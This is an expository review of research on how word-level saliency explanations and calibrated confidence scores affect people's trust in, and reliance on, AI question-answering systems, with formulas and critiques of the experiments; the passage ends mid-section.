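# How saliency explanations and model confidence jointly affect human trust in AI question-answering systems

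## Word-level explanations, confidence scores and how trust is measured

Question-answering systems, such as search engines, voice assistants and chatbots, answer questions asked in ordinary language, sometimes showing the text they drew on. The answers are not always right, so users have to decide whether to accept each one. Designers have tried to help by adding information such as saliency explanations and confidence scores. A saliency explanation marks the words in the question or source text that most influenced the answer. A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

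Developers show users word-level explanations and confidence scores in the hope that these will help them judge a model's answers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that people who can see the reasons for a prediction will check them against what they already know, and so accept good predictions and reject bad ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) says that good confidence estimates give users extra information about a network whose decisions are otherwise hard to interpret. Researchers have since tested how people respond to such displays, and the results depend a good deal on how they designed the display and what they counted as trust.

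### How a model picks an answer from a passage

In extractive question answering, the system is given a question and a passage and must pick out the part of the passage that answers the question. A standard test is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains about 100,000 crowd-sourced question-answer pairs on Wikipedia passages.

The language model BERT shows how the choice works. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers, for the token at each position i. For question answering, as *BERT* (2018) describes, training adds only two new vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The probability that the answer starts at position i is

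P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over every token j in the passage. The name for this step, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, is softmax. The same formula with E in place of S gives the end. The model then scores each span from i to j as S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, with j no earlier than i, and returns the span with the highest score.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), an experiment with SQuAD answers and several kinds of explanation, includes a question about what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The passage gives the title as Khagan and adds that he was also posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. BERT wrongly chose an answer that starts at "founder" and ends at "dynasty".

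Open-domain systems first use a retriever to fetch passages likely to contain the answer from a large collection. A reader then selects a span of text from those passages, much as BERT does.

### From a prediction to a score for each word

An attribution is a number, calculated by a stated method, for how much an input word contributed to the model's answer. A natural first choice of method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, even though an input of 0 would have produced an output of 0.

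Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole way from an empty input to the real one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the output to be explained, such as the probability of the chosen start token. The input x is a list of numbers, and xᵢ is the i-th of them. The baseline x′ is an input that represents the absence of information, and x′ᵢ is its i-th number. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros as the baseline. The variable α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the straight line from baseline to input. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to xᵢ at that position.

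In the small example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by 2 − 0 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of it.

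Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the units of each layer until it reaches the input words. The total must stay the same at every layer. Gradient-based propagation breaks this rule in Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the attention heads, which mix information between words, and to layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Their fix, conservative LRP, treats the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass. However, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main part of each layer.

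LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a model's output without access to the model's internals. It repeatedly deletes random words from the text and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts those outputs from the remaining words, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The sum uses at most K words, and their weights form the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, LIME put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

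These methods can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley value, a rival method from game theory, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective, but argued that their method is the only one of its type to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. The map still depends on which axioms the designer prefers.

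### From raw scores to coloured words

The large version of BERT represents each token by 1,024 numbers, so a 150-word passage yields more than 150,000 attributions, far too many to show anyone. Adding up each token's attributions gives it a single score. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) compared this method with using the length of the vector, which performed much worse.

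To make their maps, Pafla and colleagues computed attributions separately for the start and end tokens that BERT had picked, then averaged the two so that readers saw one map. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they combined the pieces' scores, and they averaged each punctuation mark's score with that of the nearest word. They then marked only the 15 words with the highest scores. The researchers chose 15 because participants who highlighted passages to explain their own answers had marked 14.57 words on average, and they hoped a similar cutoff would make the machine maps more human-like.

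Averaging hides whether a word mattered for the start of the answer or for its end. Once only 15 words remain, the visible scores no longer add up to the output, so the display lacks the completeness that is a reason to use integrated gradients.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Making a saliency map look more human makes it more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people), and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is unrelated to whether the model was correct.

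It is easy to mistake a plausible saliency map for evidence of how a model reached its answer. *UKP-SQuARE* (Fang, Puerto and Gurevych, 2023) presents a map from a teaching tool for question answering that most heavily marks "of what celestial body?" in the question and the answer, "sun", in the passage. The paper concludes that the model understood the main point of the question. The map is plausible, but it comes from attention weights, and attention is only one of the routes by which a word can affect an output, so the map alone cannot support that conclusion.

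Ding and Koehn tested both properties on models that predict the next word. They used grammar to test plausibility. If a model predicts a plural verb, the preceding noun scored as most important should also be plural. With a Transformer and newspaper text, the plain gradient passed this test in 55 per cent of cases, integrated gradients in 73 per cent and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, in 84 per cent. The ranking varied by network, and integrated gradients did best for two older architectures on the same text. They tested faithfulness indirectly, by checking whether the scores stayed the same when a smaller model imitated the original, or when a harmless substitution turned "the nun bought the son a gift" into "the woman bought the boy a gift".

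Researchers cannot test faithfulness directly because they cannot observe the model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, with proxy measures whose results can vary across tasks and models. An experiment that finds highlights unhelpful may therefore have tested unfaithful highlights, and there is usually no way to tell.

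An evidence passage avoids this difficulty because it is offered only as text that supports the answer, such as the Wikipedia sentence containing it, and not as an account of what influenced the model.

### Attribution for generated answers

A chatbot writes its answer token by token, so it has no single start and end to explain, but each answer token can have its own map over the source text. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each pair of source and answer tokens using the Shapley value. Calculating this value for a source token z means taking every subset of the other source tokens, measuring how much adding z improves the prediction of the answer token, and averaging the improvements, first within each subset size and then across sizes. The number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so nobody can do this directly for a real document.

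TokenShapley gets round the problem with a simpler predictor:

1. For each token in the source, it stores a numerical representation of the words leading up to that token, together with the token itself.
2. For a token in the answer, say a year, it represents the question plus the answer so far in the same way, and looks for the stored entries that are most similar.
3. Those neighbours vote on the next token. A subset of the source counts as a success if its vote yields the token that the chatbot actually wrote. In the experiments one neighbour decided the vote, so success meant that the most similar stretch of source text continued with the same token.
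4. For a vote of this kind, exact Shapley values take a feasible amount of computation. Scores for a phrase or a whole answer are sums over its tokens, and scores for a source sentence are sums over the tokens in it.

Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley with three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. On QuoteSum, where people had labelled the passage behind each key word, it found the right passage in 92.5 per cent of cases with Llama, against 83.9 per cent for a method that compares the model's internal representations. These labels record where the information is, which may not be what influenced the model's answer. In another test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness, they removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the log probability of the original response fell. With Llama, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and by 1.38 for the best setting of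 ContextCite, a rival method that directly optimises this measure. The Shapley values also describe the neighbour vote, and only indirectly the chatbot.

### Model confidence

In an extractive system, the softmax assigns a probability to the chosen answer, which can serve as a confidence score. This score can be read as the chance that the answer is right only if the model is well calibrated. Guo and colleagues give the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

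The networks of 2017 were overconfident, and Guo and colleagues found that one extra number often fixed most of the trouble. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax:

q = maxₖ [exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)]

Here zₖ is the raw score of candidate answer k, the sum runs over all candidates j, and q is the adjusted confidence in the top candidate. Developers choose T using questions with known answers. With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top candidate has confidence 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. The adjustment does not change the order of the candidates, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. It reduced calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent for one image classifier, and from 6.6 to 1.8 per cent for a model that judged film reviews. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020)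 applied the same adjustment to the ten best answers of a question-answering system before showing its confidence to people.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. If a system is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 50 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Users can ask a chatbot directly how confident it is in an answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) traces this practice from a version of GPT-3, which was trained to attach figures such as "61%" to its answers, to GPT-4, whose stated confidence was too high. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares prompts that ask for a probability, a percentage, a number from 0 to 10 or a verbal expression. The stated confidence depends partly on the wording of the prompt, though less so in larger models.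 In small models, it can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that a measure computed from their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

Larger models do better, but they differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.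 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Such a guesser is perfectly calibrated, so the Brier score evidently also rewards higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. That difference is probably more useful than calibration to a user deciding which answers to accept.

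### Why a wrong answer gets a map too

Every attribution method described above takes an output and estimates which words contributed to it. In the formula for integrated gradients, F is the score of the answer the model chose. If the model had chosen another answer, F would have been a different function, with a different map. Ribeiro and colleagues separately explain each of an image classifier's top three guesses, at most one of which can be the best label. In the Genghis Khan example, the map for "founder of the Yuan dynasty" highlights, among other words, "posthumously declared", which is relevant to the question but supports the wrong answer.

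A neat saliency map is not evidence that the answer is right, and its colours don't show how likely the answer is to be right. Because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, the raw attributions for a probability add up to roughly that probability when the baseline output is near zero, so their total does in a sense contain the model's confidence. But a display that shows only the top 15 words loses this total, and even the full total would be an uncalibrated score.

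A saliency map might still help indirectly. A reader who sees that the model relied on "Posting" and "Host" has good reason to be suspicious. But a model can reach a right answer using odd words or a wrong answer using sensible ones, and only experiments can show how often readers draw the right conclusion.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Pafla and colleagues gave participants a trust scale after the last question. The scale was based on several validated ones but had not been validated as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Another measure is user confidence, which is how sure people are of their own judgement and is distinct from model confidence.

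Reliance is whether a person accepts the answer, rejects it or changes their own. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. In a study by González and colleagues, participants gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents of their bonus for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for rejecting either. Accepting an answer therefore earned them money on average if it was more likely right than wrong.

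A person can report high trust and still check every answer, or report low trust and accept everything because checking is tedious. A rise on a trust scale therefore says little about whether a display improved anyone's decisions. For that, researchers often report judgement accuracy, the share of answers that a person judges correctly:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of the system's answers that are right, a is the rate at which people accept right answers, and b is the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Suppose a new display raises both acceptance rates, a from .80 to .90 and b from .40 to .50.

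| | a | b | a − b | Accuracy if p = .5 | Accuracy if p = .8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | .80 | .40 | .40 | .70 | .76 |
| After | .90 | .50 | .40 | .70 | .82 |

When the system is right half the time, people's accuracy in judging its answers stays at .70. When it is right 80 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises from .76 to .82 because they accept more answers from a system that is usually right. Someone who accepted every answer would score .80. Error detection, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, does not improve by its simplest measure, as the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stays at .40.

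This is why González and colleagues chose questions on which their system was right exactly half the time. At p = .5 the formula reduces to ½ + (a − b)/2, so accuracy can rise only if a − b increases. The design is less realistic, because half of the answers are wrong and a generally suspicious person does better than they would with a good system. Reporting a and b separately avoids this trade-off.

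### The four conditions behind a joint effect

To learn what an explanation and a confidence score do together, a study needs four conditions: neither display, explanation only, confidence only, and both. The joint effect is the result of showing both, compared with each alone and with neither. One number captures whether the displays reinforce or duplicate each other:

interaction = both − explanation only − confidence only + neither

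Suppose accuracy is .60 with neither display, .66 with the explanation, .70 with the confidence score and .71 with both. Showing both raises accuracy by .11 over showing neither, but by only .01 over showing the confidence score alone. The explanation adds .06 when shown by itself, so the interaction is .01 − .06 = −.05, meaning that the score already provided most of the explanation's benefit. A positive interaction would mean that each display made the other more useful, for example if a low score prompted people to read the highlights carefully. An estimate of the interaction is less precise than a comparison of two groups because it includes the sampling error of all four.

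A study that lacks one of the conditions cannot measure the joint effect, however many participants it has. González and colleagues had more than 500, but every condition with an evidence passage also included the system's calibrated confidence. Their results can show whether evidence adds anything to a confidence score, but not what the evidence would have done alone or whether the score changed how people read it.

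## Highlights alone: machine and human explanations of reading-comprehension answers

Pafla and colleagues tested highlights without showing a model confidence score, although BERT's probabilities could have supplied one. Participants judged answers to SQuAD questions with various kinds of highlights or with none, which covers two of the four conditions needed to test a joint effect. After each judgement, they stated their own confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

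### Collecting human explanations

The researchers used the large version of BERT, with about 335 million parameters, and chose 40 SQuAD questions with passages of 125 to 175 words. BERT had answered half of the questions wrongly. To find these errors, they ran BERT on the whole SQuAD validation set and picked out the 364 questions on which its answer shared no words with the accepted ones. They then checked the questions by hand. The wrong answers were therefore clearly wrong, and people might respond differently to answers that are nearly right.

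Forty online participants each answered four of the questions and explained their answers by highlighting words in the passage or writing a short text. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. About 88 per cent of the participants' answers were right.

Two coders classed 60 of the 82 explanations written by people as copies or paraphrases of the passage, and only 6 as clarifying something or ruling out a tempting alternative. The rest were misunderstandings or poor attempts. One question asked for the highest annual fee for non-boarding pupils at British public schools. The passage gives £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders, and a participant explained the answer by noting that the larger figure applied to boarders. Few SQuAD passages contain such a contrast, so there is often little to explain beyond where the answer is.

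### Overlap between human and machine maps

The human highlights overlapped little with the maps from integrated gradients and conservative LRP. Pafla and colleagues measured overlap as the average of 1 − |x − y| over the words a person highlighted, where x is the human score (1 for each of these words) and y is the machine score. If machine scores lie between 0 and 1, this equals the average machine score on those words.

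| | Person and BERT both right or both wrong | Only one of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 21.55% | 15.86% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.68% | 20.82% |

These percentages are not shares of words in common. The measure also ignores every word that people left unmarked, so a map that gave every word the top score would reach 100 per cent. The ranking depends on the cutoff too. When the researchers kept only the 15 highest-scoring words, as they did for the maps they showed participants, conservative LRP overlapped more with the human highlights than integrated gradients did.

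The machine maps may be right despite the low overlap, because people highlighted words to justify their own answers, not to show what had affected BERT's. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a more direct check, which masks the chosen words and measures how much the model's prediction changes. With Llama 3 and Mistral, the words listed in the models' own explanations could affect the prediction more than the words that people chose. Human highlights are probably the most plausible maps available, but they are not necessarily faithful to how a model reached its answer.

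### How participants judged the answers

In the main experiment, 136 new participants each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, with the passage in front of them. The researchers told everyone that an AI had produced the answers and explanations, even where people had written them, and did not reveal how often the answers were right. Anyone who judged all eight correctly earned a 50p bonus.

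Seventy-six people in five groups worked on the same set of questions with different highlights. One group saw machine-generated saliency maps from integrated gradients, and another saw maps from conservative LRP. The third saw highlights made by the earlier participants, the fourth saw only the answer marked in the passage, and the fifth saw no marks. The answer-only display is a useful control because highlights might help people simply by showing them where to look.

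The other 60 participants had a slightly harder set of questions and saw an explanation written by a person, an explanation from ChatGPT, an extract from the passage, or nothing. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, so it had to justify wrong answers too.

BERT's wrong answer to a question about Genghis Khan's posthumous title illustrates the difficulty. The right answer, "Khagan", comes near the start of a long sentence, and BERT's answer, "founder of the Yuan dynasty", comes in brackets at the end. Among other words, conservative LRP marked "father (as he was also" and "posthumously declared", which come just before the wrong answer. A reader who checks whether the marked words fit the question will find "posthumously" and may stop there. To catch the error, the reader has to notice that "founder" is hardly a title and then go back to "The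 title Khagan". The marks don't prompt either step, even if they accurately show what led BERT to the wrong answer.

Across all nine groups, participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95 per cent) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48 per cent). Under-reliance was rare, but over-reliance was common. The highlights did not clearly change this:

| Display | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 81% |
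| No highlights | 95 of 120 | 79% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 | 72% |
| Answer only | 86 of 120 | 72% |

The differences between these five groups were not significant (p = .28). The text groups did not differ significantly either (p = .33). People in those groups made 92 correct judgements out of 120 with human explanations, 87 with none, and 81 with either ChatGPT's explanations or extracts. The result for human highlights is also hard to compare with the others because that group judged answers that people had given, and the wrong answers it saw may have differed from BERT's.

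Participants' opinions of the displays differed more than their judgements did. They rated both kinds of machine map significantly less helpful than human highlights; integrated gradients scored 1.2 points lower on a five-point scale. They also took longer with integrated gradients than with human highlights. However, marking only the answer did about as well as human highlights on both measures, so people may have valued the human highlights mainly for directing them to the answer.

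Trust did not differ significantly between the four groups that saw highlights. Among the text groups, people trusted the AI more when they saw extracts than when they saw ChatGPT's explanations, though they judged answers equally well with either.

The machine maps were rated poorly, but more faithful highlights might not have helped much. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of faithfulness with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The researchers had built the AI's rule, so they knew which part of each graph it used. They made the highlights overlap with that part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent and asked participants to predict the AI's decisions. Accuracy was lower at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some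 participants predicted well above chance. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, which is a reason to be cautious about ratings of helpfulness.

### Whether distrust made people better judges

Participants who trusted the AI less were better at judging its answers. The correlation between trust and performance was −.38 among the 106 people who had seen either highlights or text explanations. Satisfaction and perceived helpfulness also correlated negatively with performance, at about −.25 each. Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a convincing explanation is welcome when the answer is right but can lead people to accept a wrong one. They speculate that people did best with integrated gradients because its less helpful maps made them check the text more carefully.

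The negative correlation is partly due to the design, as the researchers acknowledge, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong. For example, a wary person might accept 90 per cent of right answers and 35 per cent of wrong ones, while a trusting person accepts 98 and 60 per cent. If half the answers are right, the wary person judges 77.5 per cent of all answers correctly and the trusting person 69 per cent. If 90 per cent are right, the wary person judges 87.5 per cent correctly and the trusting person 92.2 per cent, so the same distrust would go with worse performance.

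Low trust could also be a result of judging well, rather than its cause. Participants who had spotted four errors in eight answers had good reason to report low trust by the time they filled in the trust scale.

A hiring experiment gives this reading some support. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of a system whose scores were 40 per cent too low for three of them. People trusted the inaccurate scores less, and the degree to which the scores violated their expectations statistically accounted for the full drop. The experiment also supports the dilemma, because people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

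The evidence that integrated gradients helped is much weaker. The integrated-gradients group made only two more correct judgements than the group without highlights, and 11 more (9 percentage points) than the answer-only group. If every judgement were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 9-point difference would be about −2 to 20 points. But each group's 120 judgements came from 15 people, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

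Pafla and colleagues call their study underpowered and cite a meta-analysis in which the effect of explanations on performance could be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 15 per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The result is compatible with highlights helping a little, doing some harm, or having no effect.

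The suggestion that unconvincing maps make people more careful is still worth testing. People did spend longer with integrated gradients than with human highlights, but they may have found the maps confusing. Researchers could separate these explanations by making some participants wait before they answer, whichever map they see. If integrated gradients help because people take longer, human highlights with a delay should work as well.

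### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla and colleagues suspect that people judge a map by how closely it matches the one they would have drawn. They call this "explanation confirmation bias" and noticed it in their own reactions. While preparing the study, they liked maps that marked the words they would have marked and were disappointed by the others. They also cite an earlier experiment on visual decisions in which some participants felt reassured by explanations that agreed with them, whether or not they were right.

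Their ratings only loosely fit this idea. Participants rated human highlights higher in quality than integrated gradients when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong. The researchers infer that readers agree on which words support a right answer and give lower ratings to maps that miss them. However, participants also preferred the answer-only display to integrated gradients for right answers, so they may just have disliked scattered highlights.

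Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tested the underlying mechanism with images. They proposed that people first assume an AI will classify an image as they would, and then revise this expectation by comparing its saliency map with the map they would have given for each possible label. In their model, the probability that a person assigns to label c after seeing map e for image x is

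P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels c′. P(c | x) is the person's expectation before seeing the map. The other factor depends on how similar the map is to the person's own map for that label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, and a larger λ makes a mismatch count more heavily against a label. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that the AI will call an image a toaster, with a quill as the only alternative. The saliency map has a similarity of .3 to the map this person would draw for a toaster and .8 to the map they would draw for a quill. With λ = 3, the probability of "toaster" falls from .80 to .47.

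To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 images and the classifier ResNet-50. One group predicted the classifier's labels without saliency maps, another predicted them with maps, and two more groups drew the regions they considered important for each label. The predictions of the theory's model correlated strongly with the responses of people who saw maps (ρ = .86), and the model did better than a version that ignored the maps. The maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but slightly hurt their predictions when it was right. For 33 of the 89 images, people predicted worse with a map than without one.

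This is good evidence that people compare the AI's maps with their own, at least for images. But comparing is not in itself a bias. When the AI's label is hidden, people can reasonably expect "quill" if the map fits "quill" better than "toaster". In question answering, the user already sees the answer and must judge whether it is right. It would be a bias if a familiar-looking map made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

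Pafla and colleagues could not test for this, because every explanation in their study supported the answer beside it. They recommend an experiment that also pairs good explanations with wrong answers and bad explanations with right ones. In a more specific test, each participant would first answer the question and highlight the supporting words. The researchers would then show the system's answer with a saliency map, chosen at random to be either similar to the participant's highlights or very different from them.

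Because the match would be random, it would not indicate whether the answer was right. If a close match still made people accept more wrong answers, the bias would be the cause. The analysis would have to separate people who gave the same answer as the system from those who did not, since people may like a map only because they agree with the answer.

Several experiments come close to this design. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people identified birds with an AI's help, and some explanations were incorrect even when the advice was correct. According to a review by Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), which used a video task, participants who saw poor explanations agreed less with the AI, apparently even when it was right, although its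 accuracy was the same for every group. Both experiments show that bad explanations can cause under-reliance, but neither measured how closely an explanation matched the one the participant would have given.

Another approach is to remove people's expectations. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) disguised the task for some participants so that they could not use their intuitions about it. These participants agreed with the AI 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for those who saw the task undisguised. Intuition evidently gives people grounds for disagreeing with an AI, and readers who have no idea which words should matter cannot judge whether a saliency map highlights the right ones.

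Not all the evidence supports a bias. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) suggested that misaligned explanations might reinforce people's first impressions, but found no strong evidence of this beyond a general tendency to stick with the first decision whatever the explanation.

### Predicting BERT's answers from highlights

Prior beliefs can also distort comparisons between attribution methods. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed this in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, using BERT and SQuAD 2.0. They asked 123 people to read questions and passages and select the words that the model would choose as its answer. Some participants saw highlights on the ten highest-scoring tokens for the start of the model's answer and the ten for its end, calculated with either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Others saw no highlights.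 After each question, participants saw the model's answer, so they could learn how it behaved.

Participants could often predict an ordinary model's answer by finding the true answer. The researchers therefore trained a second BERT model to choose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. They also tested the ordinary model on passages with added sentences designed to mislead machines but not people. The table gives the share of answers that participants predicted correctly.

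| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | .45 | .84 | .79 |
| Ordinary model, misleading sentences | .38 | .52 | .49 |
| Model with the odd rule | .16 | .58 | .69 |

Highlights helped a good deal, but the better method depended on the model. Integrated gradients worked better with the ordinary model, and plain gradients worked better with the unusual one. A study that used only the ordinary model, as most do, would have recommended integrated gradients.

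With the ordinary model, integrated gradients also raised the share of people who selected the true answer from .46 to .88, probably because the highlights helped them find it in the passage. This may explain the gain with that model, but without an answer-only display, the experiment could not measure how much of the gain came from this. The results with the odd model are better evidence that people learned something about how the model worked, since they moved away from the true answer and towards the model's choice.

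In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one was the ordinary model and the other followed the odd rule, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with plain gradients, which was not a significant difference. When the weaker model was a smaller version of BERT that made more mistakes but behaved sensibly, they chose correctly 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients but only 52 per cent with integrated gradients, which is close to chance. In this comparison, participants complained of irrelevant words in about half of their comments on integrated gradients and about 15 per cent of those on plain gradients.

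These results are compatible with those of Pafla and colleagues. Highlights can help people work out what a model will answer, but that does not help someone who can already see the answer and wants to know whether it is right. González, Rogers and Søgaard suggest using passages about fictional worlds, about which readers have no prior beliefs. Such passages would also suit a test of explanation confirmation bias.

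### Letting people regroup the words

Pafla and colleagues advise designers to offer saliency maps as a way to explore a text and not to call them explanations. They think the maps may be more useful for longer documents, since participants could easily read the study's texts in full. Pafla has since moved further from the idea that an explanation is something to extract from a model, arguing in *Public Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) that understanding arises as people use a system.

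Others have tried to make the maps easier to use. In a study of fake-review detection, described in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants asked for fewer and better-chosen highlights, with notes on why the marked words mattered. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users divide a text into groups of words, though they cannot edit the scores. The tool scores the groups much as LIME scores single words, but in a way that estimates each group's Shapley value. It runs the model ten times on each altered copy of the text and records how often the response meets a test set by the user, such as containing the word "no".

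In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who did not want to eat raw meat. The restaurant's only dish was steak tartare, and the model correctly answered no. With whole sentences as groups, the map gave the highest scores to the two sentences containing these facts. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the new map gave high scores to the specific facts. The tool's fidelity score, a proxy for faithfulness, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

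The researchers evaluated the tool in two stages. In the first, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used it to explain answers in five kinds of task, including SQuAD questions. The experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 out of 7 and the novices rated it 3.0, but both groups said it helped them understand the model (5.8 and 6.3).

Four machine-learning experts then compared the human-made maps with maps from two automatic methods, choosing the most helpful of the three in each case. They preferred the human-made map 64 per cent of the time overall and 63 per cent on SQuAD. If each expert made all ten comparisons, the overall figure is based on 40 choices.

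A tool like this could encourage explanation confirmation bias, because a user might keep regrouping words until the map looks right. Boyle and colleagues try to guard against this by showing how the model's output changes as the highest-scoring groups are removed or added back. They concede that the check is partly circular, since the scores also come from removing text. They did not test trust or error detection, so it is unclear whether the experts would have judged the model's answers more accurately with the maps they preferred.

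## How readers misjudge the importance shown by coloured words

A faithful saliency map can still mislead people, because they may not read its colours as intended. Many maps give words with higher scores a darker background, and their designers assume that readers will judge importance by the shade alone. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that other factors, such as the length of a word, also affected how important it seemed.

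### What participants saw and rated

In the main experiment, 50 crowd workers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews. They believed that an AI was classifying the reviews as positive or negative and that the shades of red showed how much each word had influenced it. They rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one randomly chosen word or punctuation mark in each sentence had been to the model. This produced 7,500 ratings.

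The researchers drew the scores at random, separately for each participant. Long words were therefore no darker on average than short ones, so any link between a word's length and its rating had to come from the readers.

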